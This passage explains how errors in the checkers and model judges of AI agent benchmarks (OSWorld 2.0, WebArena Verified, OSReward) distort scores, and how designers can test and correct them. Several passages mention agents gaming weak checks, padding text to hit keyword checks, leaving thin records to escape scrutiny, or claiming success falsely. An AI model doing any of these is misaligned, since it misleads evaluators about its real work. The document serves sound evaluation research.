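The OSWorld runs in the audit used OSWorld-Verified, a version of the benchmark that had already been repaired. About ten people spent roughly two months working on the 300 reported problems. They changed the checkers where they could and the instructions only when necessary, to keep the tasks the same and the scores as comparable as possible.

When instructions were ambiguous, XLANG Lab often added more reference solutions and gave full marks to a result that matched any of them. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which had an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs together also double-spaces the empty line, while selecting them separately leaves it unchanged. A user would accept either document, so the checker has to accept both.

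The team made other checkers more tolerant, so that they now ignore dollar signs in currency fields, for example, and accept a range of shades for a named colour. Where the instruction was the problem, the team made it more specific, for example by asking for a PNG file made with only the built-in features of the image editor GIMP. Dong and colleagues found eight false negatives among 57 later failures, which suggests that the repair was far from complete, although there is no comparable audit of the original version.

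The original WebArena and *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark of web tasks, compare text in the same three ways. An exact match requires the answer to be identical to the reference, so it can reject "Jan" when the reference is "January". An inclusion match looks for the reference anywhere in the answer, so it can accept an answer that lists the right month among several wrong ones. A fuzzy match uses a language model to judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing.

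*WebArena Verified* audits and repairs all 812 WebArena tasks. It replaces inclusion matching with comparisons suited to each type of data. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of a request for monthly order counts, where the agent's answer contains "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The checker converts these to full lower-case month names and the counts to numbers before comparing them with the reference.

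The revision also made some checks stricter. Agents now have to return their answer in a fixed structure and state whether they retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page. On one kind of retrieval task, the original checker passed agents that opened the right page but never reported the data, and the revised checker fails them. The revision reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one agent tested.

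But WebArena Verified's new checks can also cause false negatives. For many tasks, they look for a particular request in a record of the browser's network traffic. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) introduces Baya, an agent that can call a website's programming interface directly. Baya can create the forum post a user asked for without producing the browser request that the check requires, so it gets no credit. For such tasks, the paper uses WebArena Verified's revised instructions with WebArena's original outcome checks. Refusing credit would be reasonable if the benchmark were meant to test browser use and the instructions required a browser.

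### Testing a checker with several correct solutions

Designers can find many false negatives before release by having people solve the task independently. Two people do this for each OSWorld 2.0 task, but they may both choose the obvious solution. If one competent person in ten would use a particular alternative solution, the chance that neither of two people uses it is 0.9², or 81%. It would take 29 people to bring the chance that nobody uses it below 5%.

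Reviewers can also read the checks and look for requirements that a valid solution might not meet. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions. This figure does not measure how many valid solutions the tests actually rejected.

A cheaper method reverses the near-miss test. The designer starts with a correct final state and changes only what the instruction leaves open. Every variant must get full credit. For the invented expense claim, these variants could include:

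| Correct variant | Checker error it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The account code is "6210 Travel" | The checker accepts only one label |
| The receipts are photographs | The checker reads only text in PDFs |
| All receipts are in one file | The checker expects a certain number of files |
| The hotel bill has one line per night | The checker compares lines instead of totals |
| The agent deleted its first draft and started again | The checker looks only at the first draft |

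Someone who knows the company's rules should confirm each variant first. If the accounts department requires a separate file for each receipt, the combined file isn't a correct variant, and that requirement has to be in the instruction or the policy document.

Yin and colleagues used this method in a benchmark of 222 tasks with 1,344 valid variants, of which 840 differ only in presentation and 504 use another implementation or route. They asked 19 models to write a checker for each task without seeing these variants. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones. These results matter for benchmark design because coding agents wrote OpenComputer's checkers and some of OSWorld 2.0's tests.

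The low acceptance rates came mostly from checkers that rejected every solution to a task, right or wrong. These checkers produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections in the records of nine models. Running one correct solution through each checker would have exposed the problem. The remaining false rejections came from checkers that accepted at least one test case, so finding them can require a wider range of solutions.

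The models tested their own checkers but still missed these errors. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that allowed only listed tools, and the list omitted a harmless query that the task permitted. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own test solution didn't use that query, and it never passed either, because the model had used up its allowed test runs. In other cases, a model's tests passed but covered only solutions that its checker already accepted. For example, one checker for a repair to Django, a web framework, barred changes to some files that a valid repair could edit, but the model had tested it only with changes to a different file.

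Official checkers tend to accept wrong solutions rather than reject valid ones. Zhang and colleagues tested 146 tasks from τ²-bench with harmless variants, such as a correct solution with an extra query that changes nothing. No checker rejected a harmless variant, but on 33 tasks the checker accepted at least one near miss. Testing correct variants is therefore especially important for generated checkers, while near misses may reveal more errors in older, hand-written ones.

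Both tests depend on correct labels. Zhang and colleagues also altered or cut short the reference solutions to 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, producing 133 variants. The official tests accepted 44 of these variants, and on closer review 34 of the 44 still met every requirement. Making the tests reject all 44 would have corrected ten false positives but created 34 false negatives.

### Comparing verdicts on real runs

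Designers can imagine only some of the ways to complete a task, so real runs are useful even after careful testing. OpenComputer has an automated loop for this, which compares each checker's verdicts with those of a language model:

1. Wei and colleagues generate about 15 easy or moderate tasks for each application. A strong agent should usually complete them, so a failed check is a reason to suspect the checker.
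2. The agent attempts each task, and the software saves the trajectory and the final state.
3. A language model reviews the run and decides whether it meets each condition. The checker separately examines the same final state.
4. A comparison program finds the conditions on which they disagree and classifies each disagreement as an agent failure or a checker error.
5. For checker errors, the loop revises the checker and runs it again on the saved state, up to three times per task.

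The loop may change the checker's code, the functions the checker uses to read the application, and their documentation, but not the recorded run, the final state, the goal or the expected outcome. Without this restriction, it could produce agreement by making the goal easier or altering the evidence.

In one task, the agent had to import three images into the photo program darktable, give them star ratings and attach a tag to all of them. The language model marked all ten conditions as satisfied, but the checker rejected the four that concerned the tag. The checker had queried the wrong database for the list of tags, and when the query failed, it recorded the tag as missing. After the repair, the same saved state passed all ten checks. With equal weights, the agent's partial score rose from 60% to 100%.

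A checker that can't read the information it needs should report an error instead of a failed checkpoint. The designers would then have found this problem the first time the query failed, without a second check by a language model.

Wei and colleagues ran 450 such tasks, and 159 had at least one disagreement. They attributed 76 of these to the checkers, or 16.9% of all runs, even though the checkers had already passed their unit and integration tests. The loop repaired 68 of the 76, 47 of them in one round. On a separate set of 120 tasks, the checkers' agreement with human verdicts rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. These figures include both valid solutions that the checkers rejected and invalid ones they accepted, so they don't give a false-negative rate.

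The loop's main weakness is its dependence on the language model. The model judge agreed with people on only 95 of the same 120 tasks, while the final checkers agreed with them on 113. The fourth step is essential because a checker that changed whenever the judge disagreed could become worse. The loop also can't find an error that the checker and the judge both make. A designer can reduce both risks by having people review a sample of the disagreements and a smaller sample of the agreements.

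Experts can find alternatives that neither programmers nor language models would think of. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents make sound decisions in industrial data analysis. In a first study, certified quality-improvement experts reviewed 30 checkpoints. Their review led the designers to accept Welch's test as an alternative when groups have unequal variances, provided that the agent declares it. Welch's test is sound in that situation because it compares averages without assuming that the groups vary by the same amount.

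The designers then finalized the rules and had experts review 60 new checkpoints. This order matters because a designer who keeps adding alternatives while looking at the results may add more for the agents whose runs get the most attention. The correction is small, and the paper doesn't report how much it changed any agent's score.

### Loosening the check, tightening the instruction or removing the task

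When a check rejects valid solutions and the range of valid results is limited, *OSWORLD 2.0* makes the check more tolerant or uses a model judge with narrow questions. Otherwise, it makes the instruction more specific or removes the task.

A looser check preserves the task and allows designers to rescore saved runs, but it can accept wrong work. Suppose the claims website's menu contains not only the two acceptable account codes, "6210" and "6210 Travel", but also "62100 Training" and "6210 Travel (closed)", an account that the company no longer uses. Four possible rules give these results:

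| Agent's choice | Correct? | Equals "6210" | Contains "6210" | Contains "6210" as a whole word | Is on a list of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6210 | Yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 6210 Travel | Yes | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| 62100 Training | No | fail | **pass** | fail | fail |
| 6210 Travel (closed) | No | fail | **pass** | **pass** | fail |

The exact rule has one false negative. Searching for "6210" anywhere in the text removes that false negative but creates two false positives. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, uses whole-word matching so that "10" doesn't match part of "100". Whole-word matching also excludes the training account here. Only the list of accepted values gets all four cases right, because the menu is short enough for a designer to check every option.

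Lists are less practical for written reports, where designers may search for keywords or numbers instead. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Grades the Graders?* that an agent can get a perfect score from such a check by submitting loose text containing the right numbers. Zhang and colleagues instruct their checker-writing agent to make each check as lenient as it can be while still separating correct work from wrong work. After loosening a check, a designer should therefore rerun the near-miss states as well as the correct variants.

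A more specific instruction suits cases where the user would plausibly have a preference. "Join the files and keep one header row" removes the ambiguity without making the task much easier. "Use account code 6210" would also give the claim a single right answer, but the agent would no longer have to find the code. An instruction that specifies only the format, such as "enter the four-digit code without its name", still requires the agent to find it. Agents have to attempt the task again after the instruction changes, because their earlier runs followed a different one.

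Shi and colleagues criticise an OSWorld 2.0 task that asks the agent to arrange a meeting by email and calendar. They report that a small difference in route, format or timing gives the agent a score of zero. A difference in route or format should rarely matter. Timing is harder to judge because they don't quote the instruction. A meeting at quarter past three is wrong if the user asked for three o'clock, but if the user asked for any time that afternoon, the checker should accept every free slot. Either way, a score of zero gives the agent no credit for the rest of its work, which partial credit is supposed to prevent.

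Removing a task is the safest remedy when nobody can describe its valid results in advance, but it can mean losing much of the benchmark. The SWE-bench screening led to the removal of 68.3% of the tasks. Sometimes so many tasks have problems that evaluators abandon the whole benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. By July, the company had found flaws in SWE-bench Pro and withdrawn the recommendation.

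Removing tasks also changes what a benchmark measures. Requests such as "make this presentation clearer" are more likely to be removed than tasks with one exact answer, because people disagree about the result. If a designer removes every disputed task, the benchmark may have reliable checkers but few of the open-ended jobs that people give to agents. Publishing the removed tasks and the reasons for removing them would let readers see which kinds of work are missing.

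## Validating model judges that grade checkpoints

A designer who wants to keep open-ended tasks can use a model judge to grade the parts that a program can't. Suppose the invented expense claim must also explain why the hotel cost more than the company's limit. "A conference had filled the cheaper hotels" is acceptable, but so are hundreds of other sentences, and a search for the word "conference" would reject many of them. A language model can instead answer a narrow question, such as "Does the text give a reason for the high price?"

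The judge can accept bad answers and reject good ones. It might accept "This hotel was above the usual limit", which sounds like an explanation but gives no reason. It might also reject a good reason because the text doesn't name the conference, even though the task didn't require the name. Screenshots cause similar errors, since a form can look complete even if the website never saved it.

Narrow questions seem easier for people too. When Qin and colleagues had people rate an agent's overall progress from its log, the raters agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.466). Agreement on single checklist items was perfect, though only 12 items had labels from two people.

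### OSWorld 2.0's validation

To validate the judges for *OSWORLD 2.0*, Yuan and colleagues prepared three states for each of 20 tasks. They took the states from agents' attempts and added some by hand where necessary. People labelled the checkpoints that a model would grade, and four judges then graded the same checkpoints. The plain measure counts every decision equally:

agreement = number of correct judge decisions / total number of judge decisions

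The second measure takes account of the points at stake. Let wᵢ be the weight of checkpoint i, and let aᵢ be 1 if the judge gives the same answer as the human label and 0 if it does not. Then

score-weighted agreement = (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

| Judge | Agreement | Score-weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 94.9% | 93.6% |
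| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 98.6% |

The number of mistakes can fall while the number of points they affect rises, as happened when GPT-5.4 used more reasoning effort. The judges were generally more reliable on text than on images.

These are good results, but the sample is small. The three states of a task share the same questions, so a badly worded question can cause an error in all three. This makes the test closer to 20 independent cases than to 60. The test also covers only these four judges, not Claude Opus 4.8, which graded Anthropic's runs.

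Changing the judge can change the scores considerably. When Qin and colleagues ran their own judge three times on the same trajectories, its scores were very consistent, with an alpha of 0.905. When they replaced it with Claude Haiku 4.5, the rank correlation between the two judges' scores was only 0.615. A consistent judge may still be wrong, so each new judge needs to be checked against human judgments.

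### What an agreement rate hides

Let p be the share of checkpoints that are really satisfied, a the share of those that the judge accepts, and r the share of unsatisfied checkpoints that it rejects. Agreement is then

agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × r

If 90% of the checkpoints are unsatisfied, a judge that always answers "no" agrees with people 90% of the time. It rejects every unsatisfied checkpoint (r = 1), but it also rejects every satisfied one (a = 0).

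Two judges with the same agreement can also have opposite effects on a score. In this invented example, an agent satisfied 100 of 1,000 checkpoints:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied checkpoints accepted | 30 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Unsatisfied checkpoints rejected | 900 of 900 | 830 of 900 |
| Agreement | 93% | 93% |
| Checkpoints that receive credit | 30 | 170 |

The strict judge denies the agent most of the credit it earned. The lenient judge gives credit for 170 checkpoints, 70 of which the agent didn't satisfy. Designers therefore need to publish a and r separately. The average of the two, called *balanced accuracy*, is a useful summary because a judge that always gives the same answer gets only 50%.

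Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort and Claude Opus 4.6 were sometimes stricter than people. They don't give separate error rates for grading too strictly and too leniently, or the share of checkpoints that were satisfied, so readers can't tell whether Sonnet 4.6's remaining errors raise or lower scores.

Restricting a comparison to one kind of answer can also hide errors. Shi and colleagues converted some items on a judge's grading list into programs and report that the programs agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items it had passed. This figure excludes the items the judge had failed, so a program that passed everything would have scored 100%.

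The test set also needs wrong states that are easy to mistake for right ones. For the hotel explanation, useful examples are an explanation that only restates the price, a good reason for a different hotel, and a reason that contradicts the employee's emails. An empty text field is a poor test because almost any judge will reject it. The designer needs a fair number of hard cases, because a judge with a 5% error rate on them still has about a 5% chance of grading 60 in a row correctly.

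### Runs that look finished

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured false positives and false negatives for 27 judges. They collected 1,019 attempts at web, mobile, Ubuntu and Windows tasks, of which 43% had succeeded. Three people independently labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each judge saw the last five screenshots, along with the agent's written reasoning and actions for every step, and decided whether the whole task had succeeded.

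A harder set contains 284 of these attempts, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed on. About 70% of the 284 failed, and many of the failures look like successes.

| Judge | All: successes accepted | All: failures rejected | Hard: successes accepted | Hard: failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.7% | 87.7% | 72.1% | 65.2% |
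| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 62.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |

Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on the hard set, at 69.7%. A judge that always answered "fail" would have had the same accuracy, because failures made up 69.7% of the set. But its balanced accuracy would have been 50%, compared with 69.7% for Opus 4.8.

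Sonnet 4.6, which agreed best with people in OSWorld 2.0's test, accepted more than half of the failed runs in the hard set. The two results are compatible. In OSWorld 2.0 the judge answers narrow questions about particular results, whereas in the hard set it had to assess a whole run from partial evidence, and Sun and colleagues chose those cases because they were confusing. Still, a judge's high agreement rate on one set of states is weak evidence of how it will handle failed runs that look successful.

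Most judges were too lenient. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all judges, and about two to one among the strongest. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. A few judges, including Haiku 4.5, were too strict.

Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to judges relying on the agent's own account. When they removed the text about the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed, compared with 5–7% when they changed which screenshots the judge saw. If they are right, judges would find it hard to reject a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, so the text helped overall, and removing only the reasoning lowered it by just 1.8 points. A more direct test would add false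 claims of success to failed runs, or delete such claims, and count how many verdicts change.

Neither majority voting nor extra reasoning helped much. A majority vote of the three best judges was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to fail on the same cases. Extra reasoning helped weak judges more than strong ones.

Sun and colleagues trained a small model, OS-Shepherd-9B, on nearly 100,000 judgments. Training made it much stricter but only slightly better at telling successes from failures. On the hard set, its accuracy rose from 39.4% to 60.2%. The share of failures it rejected rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, but the share of successes it accepted fell from 97.7% to 66.3%, so its balanced accuracy improved by only 6 points. Most of the 21-point gain in accuracy came from applying a stricter judge to a set with many failures.

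The small model is useful when training agents, which can require tens of thousands of judgments. Cost matters less for a benchmark. Opus 4.8 judged all 1,019 runs for about $100, or roughly 10 cents each, whereas a single attempt by the same model at an OSWorld 2.0 task costs about $72.

### "Is it finished?" and "Did this step help?"

A judge's accuracy also depends on the question it is asked. OSWorld-Pro (Dong et al.) has a judge label every step of a trajectory and compares these labels with human ones using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" answers. If 90% of the correct answers are "no", a judge that always answers "no" is 90% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 47.

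The table gives the results for the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, beside those for people:

| Question about a step | GPT-5.6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it concern? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did it make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as people at recognising completion but much worse at recognising progress. It can often see completion in the current state, but whether a step helped depends on what the agent could have done instead and what it does next. Opening last month's expense claim, for example, may lead the agent to the account code or waste ten minutes. Dong and the other developers give the example of an edit that adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug, which could defensibly be judged as progress or not.

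Feasibility is difficult to judge for a similar reason. When the agent can't find a menu option, the option may not exist, or the agent may not have found it yet. People labelled 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the judge labelled 9.7% as infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% with reasoning at maximum effort. Reasoning at maximum effort therefore made the feasibility labels worse, although it raised the completion score from 67.8 to 94.3. An average over all the questions would hide this difference, so a designer has to validate each kind of question at the setting the benchmark will use.

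The figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy on completion. OSWorld-Pro scores each answer only if the judge got the preceding ones right, so the completion figure leaves out steps where the judge had already made a mistake about progress. However, the result for whole subgoals is similar. The judge gave the right final status for 94.1% of them, compared with 95.6% for people.

Partial credit only requires a judge to decide whether each checkpoint was completed, which is easier than labeling progress. A benchmark can award points for completed checkpoints and keep the progress labels for diagnosis, where errors don't affect scores. A cheaper judge may be enough for grading completion. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93.3 on completion at about one-sixteenth of the cost of Sol, though it scored only 52.8 on progress.

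### Programs and judges on the same work

Wei and colleagues compared OpenComputer's programs with a model judge on 120 attempts that people had also graded. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence. It then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more.

| Checker | Checklist items matching people | Whole tasks matching people |
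|---|---|---|
| Programs | 97.3% | 113 of 120 |
| Model judge | 92.2% | 95 of 120 |

Wei and colleagues explain that important mistakes can look tiny on the screen. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, or format the wrong selection. A program that reads the exact cell contents can easily detect the error.

But the programs had an advantage because Wei and colleagues had already repaired them. Before the repairs, the programs' agreement with people was only 6 points higher than the judge's. The tasks in the comparison also suit programs, because the benchmark excludes 17 tasks that programs couldn't fully check. For example, a program can find the boxes and the arrow in a diagram but may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes.

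Shi and colleagues at Scale AI give the opposite case. They had coding models write 603 checking programs for office tasks, and every program gave its reference answer full marks. They then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 programs rejected the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it a perfect score, and the other 13 detected the error but reduced the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

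A judge did better on a different error after Shi and colleagues gave it access to images of the charts. It detected that an agent had drawn a bar showing a gain instead of a loss, and the document's score fell to 0.35.

The paper doesn't report how the judge graded the 38 corrupted documents, so the experiment doesn't directly compare judges with programs. For 25 of the documents, the program had no effective check on the most important number, although programs can compare numbers. For the other 13, the weights were at fault, and a gate on that number would have fixed the problem. The experiment is strong evidence for testing programs on near-miss states, but weaker evidence for replacing them with judges.

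Programs score more consistently than model judges. When Shi and colleagues gave their production judge three identical copies of one output, it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the program gave all three the same score. In OSReward, rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed 6–9% of its verdicts. These changes largely cancel out in an average over many tasks, but they can determine whether an agent is credited with completing a particular task.

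Shi and colleagues combine the two methods. They start with requirements written by professionals, use a program to check every item that a program can check accurately, and leave the rest to a judge. In the expense claim, a program would confirm that the website saved the explanation, and the judge would only have to decide whether the explanation gives a reason. This prevents the judge from giving credit for text that an agent typed but never saved.

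### A second judge for unsupported credit

Judges can also give credit to an agent that has produced nothing. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 233 tasks and looked for scores that the record of the attempt didn't support. A model judge helped grade 4,096 of the attempts. Simple rules flagged positive scores with weak evidence, such as those for attempts with no tool use or no written file. A second judge from a different model family then read the whole trajectory, the final files, the grading instructions and the first judge's reasons.

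The rules flagged 182 scores, and the second judge rejected 143 of them, or 3.5% of all judged attempts:

| What the first judge gave credit for | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated itself until it ran out of context | 86 |
| The judge mistook the reference answer for the agent's | 26 |
| The agent wrote text resembling a command but never ran it | 20 |
| The output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
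| The attempt ran out of time | 4 |

In one case, the agent had to identify a book from a picture, find out which disease killed its author, and save the answer in a file. It wrote the correct answer inside text that looked like a command to save the file, but no command ran and no file existed. The first judge gave full credit. In another case, the agent reported that a table contained no anomalies. The judge mistook the two anomalies listed in its grading instructions for the agent's answer and marked it correct.

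These errors would have distorted comparisons between models. Of the 143 cases, 124 came from the 12 smaller models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, so removing the unearned credit mostly lowered the scores of the weaker agents.

To check the corrections, human experts scored 100 attempts. The mean absolute error, which is the average gap between a judge's score and the experts' score, fell by half, from 0.098 to 0.049. The second judge reviews only positive scores that the rules have flagged, so it can't find work that the first judge wrongly rejected, or convincing false positives from attempts that involved plenty of activity.

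It also sets the whole task's score to zero, which is too coarse a penalty for a benchmark with many checkpoints. An agent that completes most of an expense claim but never saves its explanation should lose only the points for the explanation. The same review could be applied to single checkpoints, comparing each credit with the evidence for it. A second review of a random sample of rejected checkpoints would check for false negatives.

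### When the evidence is missing

A judge that has to answer "yes" or "no" will sometimes guess. Shi and colleagues at first gave their judge only the text and tables of a financial memo, without the chart images. The judge marked the items about charts as correct while stating that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". A third option, "not enough evidence", would have let it report the missing images instead of giving credit for items it couldn't check.

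Qin and colleagues' judge has this option. It accepts only displayed tool outputs and file contents as evidence, and ignores the agent's claims. Undecided items don't count towards the score, so a second figure shows how many items the judge could decide:

evidence coverage = (yes answers + no answers) / all items

The score can be misleading without the coverage. If a judge marks three items "yes", one "no" and six "not enough evidence", the score is 75%, although the judge confirmed only three of the ten. An agent could gain from leaving a poor record, because undecided failures are left out of the score. A benchmark can instead publish the range of possible scores, which here runs from 30%, if the agent failed all six undecided items, to 90%, if it satisfied them all.

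Counting every undecided item as a failure would remove the incentive to hide evidence, but it would also create false negatives. It can also make a judge look better at separating passed attempts from failed ones. When Qin and colleagues tried it, the gap between the two groups' average scores grew from 0.338 to 0.445. They kept the original rule because missing evidence doesn't show that the agent failed.

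A judge that can abstain may still ignore the evidence it has. Qin and colleagues took 218 items that the judge had marked "yes" and replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed 73.5% of its answers to "no" and 4.6% to "not enough evidence", but kept 21.9% at "yes" even though the record no longer supported them. A designer can run this near-miss test on a judge without any new attempts by agents.

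Frequent abstention usually means that the benchmark has to record more about each attempt. On a set of software repairs, the judge abstained on 42.1% of the items and gave the same score to the successful and unsuccessful attempts in 58 of 74 pairs. People who read logs from other tasks also rated passed and failed attempts similarly, at 8.86 and 7.88 out of 10 for progress, because the logs didn't always show the final files. A better judge can't recover what the log leaves out, so designers need to save the final files and give the judge access to them.

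## How checkpoint errors change the reported score

Even a well-tested benchmark will have some faulty checkers. How much they can change a published score depends on how much real progress the agent made and on how the benchmark combines its checkpoints.

### The expected partial score

Let p be the share of checkpoints that an agent really satisfied. In this section, a is the *false-positive rate*, the share of unsatisfied checkpoints that the checkers accept, and b is the *false-negative rate*, the share of satisfied checkpoints that they reject. If the checkpoints have different weights, all three are shares of points.

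The satisfied checkpoints contribute p(1 − b) to the score, because the checkers accept 1 − b of them. The unsatisfied ones contribute (1 − p)a. Together,

expected score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

With a = 10% and b = 2%, the formula gives these results:

| True score | Reported score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | +10 |
| 20% | 27.6% | +7.6 |
| 50% | 54% | +4 |
| 90% | 89.2% | −0.8 |
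| 100% | 98% | −2 |

Checkpoint errors raise the reported scores of weak agents because these agents leave more checkpoints unsatisfied, and each of these can produce a false positive. The errors lower the scores of strong agents because most of their checkpoints are satisfied and can only produce a false negative. The two effects cancel on average when the true share of satisfied checkpoints is p = a / (a + b), where a is the false positive rate and b is the false negative rate. This share is 83.3% when a is five times b.

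Gaps between agents also shrink. The agents at 50% and 90% are 40 points apart, but their reported scores differ by 35.2 points. Checkpoint errors multiply every true gap by 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's J. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic rewards in model training, derives the same factor for the strength of the training signal. Yin and colleagues' main measure of a checker is J averaged over tasks and multiplied by 100. The measure is balanced accuracy, rescaled so that a checker that always gives the same verdict gets zero.

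Adding checkpoints would reduce the random error in the score but not the 4-point bias. If checker errors were independent, the random error across OSWorld 2.0's roughly 2,943 checkpoints would be only about 0.4 points (one standard deviation) for a true score of 50%.

The errors don't change the expected ranking if a and b are the same for every agent, but they can if the rates differ. Suppose an honest agent has a true score of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%, while an agent that exploits weak checks has a true score of 50% and gets credit for 30% of the work it didn't do. If b is 2% for both, the honest agent's reported score is 60.8% and the other agent's is 64%. Yin and colleagues therefore report the false-positive rate on deliberate attacks separately from their main measure. Similarly, an agent that often takes unusual routes can have a higher b than one that works as the designer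 expected.

### Correcting a score

Solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true score:

corrected score = (reported score − a) / (1 − a − b)

If checkpoints wrongly pass 10% of failed steps (a = 0.10) and wrongly fail 2% of correct steps (b = 0.02), a reported score of 89.2% corrects to (0.892 − a) / (1 − a − b), or 90%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges and requires 1 − a − b to be nonzero.

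*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction when comparing human and AI reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made similar points. It recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones, so b was 12.9% and a was 3.2%. At these rates, the correction lowers a reported similarity of 5% to 2.1% but leaves one of 20% at 20%. The paper likewise found that the correction mattered most where the raw rates were low.

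Estimating a and b requires human labels, and errors in these estimates carry over into the corrected score. Suppose people label 100 satisfied and 100 unsatisfied checkpoints and find the rates used above. The correction lowers a reported 54% to 50%, but uncertainty about a and b alone adds a margin of about ±3.7 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes this uncertainty in its confidence interval and proposes a way to divide the labels between satisfied and unsatisfied checkpoints to shorten the interval. For an agent near 90%, b matters much more than a, so most of the labels should go to satisfied checkpoints.

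The correction works badly or fails in several situations:

- **The checker is weak.** *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. With a = 40% and b = 30%, J is 0.3, so an error of 2 points in the reported score becomes an error of 6.7 points in the corrected one.
- **The checker is worse than guessing.** If a + b exceeds 1, a higher reported score implies a lower true score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-random judgment as an assumption of the method.
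- **The result is impossible.** With a = 10%, a reported score of 8% gives a corrected score of −2.3%. Chance can cause this, but so can a false-positive rate that is too high for this agent.
- **The rates come from other agents or another judge.** The correction assumes that a and b are the same for the labelled cases and the scored ones. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) found that changing the model behind a judge can shift the balance between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.
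- **The rates describe a different unit.** An error rate for whole tasks can't correct a score made of checkpoints.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges that monitor customer-transaction agents, describes a case where the correction fails. If a judge reports no failures, scaling up zero still gives zero, and the paper argues that nobody can put an upper bound on the true failure rate without independent human data. If human labels show that the judge catches 20% of failures, and it reports none in 100 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 15%. The bound is this high because the judge misses most failures.

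A designer can avoid assuming equal error rates by having people label a random sample of the agent's own checkpoints. Suppose the checkers give the agent 60% overall and 58% on the sample, but people give it 52% there. A simple estimate adds the 2-point difference between the checkers' two scores to the human score, giving 54%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined version that multiplies this difference by a factor chosen to reduce the uncertainty. Both versions require new human labels for every agent.

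### Why binary completion is more fragile

Under binary completion, one false negative fails the whole task. If a task has n required checkpoints, each with an independent false negative rate of b, a perfect run passes with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. With 27 checkpoints and b = 1%, that probability is about 76%, while the run's expected partial score is 99%. At b = 2%, the chance of passing falls to 58%.

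False positives have much less effect, because an incomplete run passes only if the checkers wrongly accept every checkpoint it missed. If a = 10%, a run that misses one checkpoint has a 0.10 × 0.99²⁶, or 7.7%, chance of passing. A run that misses two has less than a 1% chance.

The two errors can still partly cancel out in the completion rate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 20, misses one checkpoint on 30 and misses several on the other 50. The benchmark would count about 15.2 of the real completions and 2.3 of the tasks with one missed checkpoint, for a completion rate of 17.6%. This is close to the true 20%, but the checkers have rejected almost a quarter of the real completions, and about one in eight of the completions they counted is false.

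These figures assume that checkpoint errors are independent. In practice, one cause often affects several checkpoints. If a checker can't open a file because the agent saved it in another valid format, every checkpoint that depends on the file fails. Suppose that such a problem makes all 27 checkpoints fail in 1% of perfect runs, and that no checkpoint fails in the other 99%. Each checkpoint's false-negative rate is still 1% and the expected partial score is still 99%, but 99% of perfect runs pass instead of 76%.

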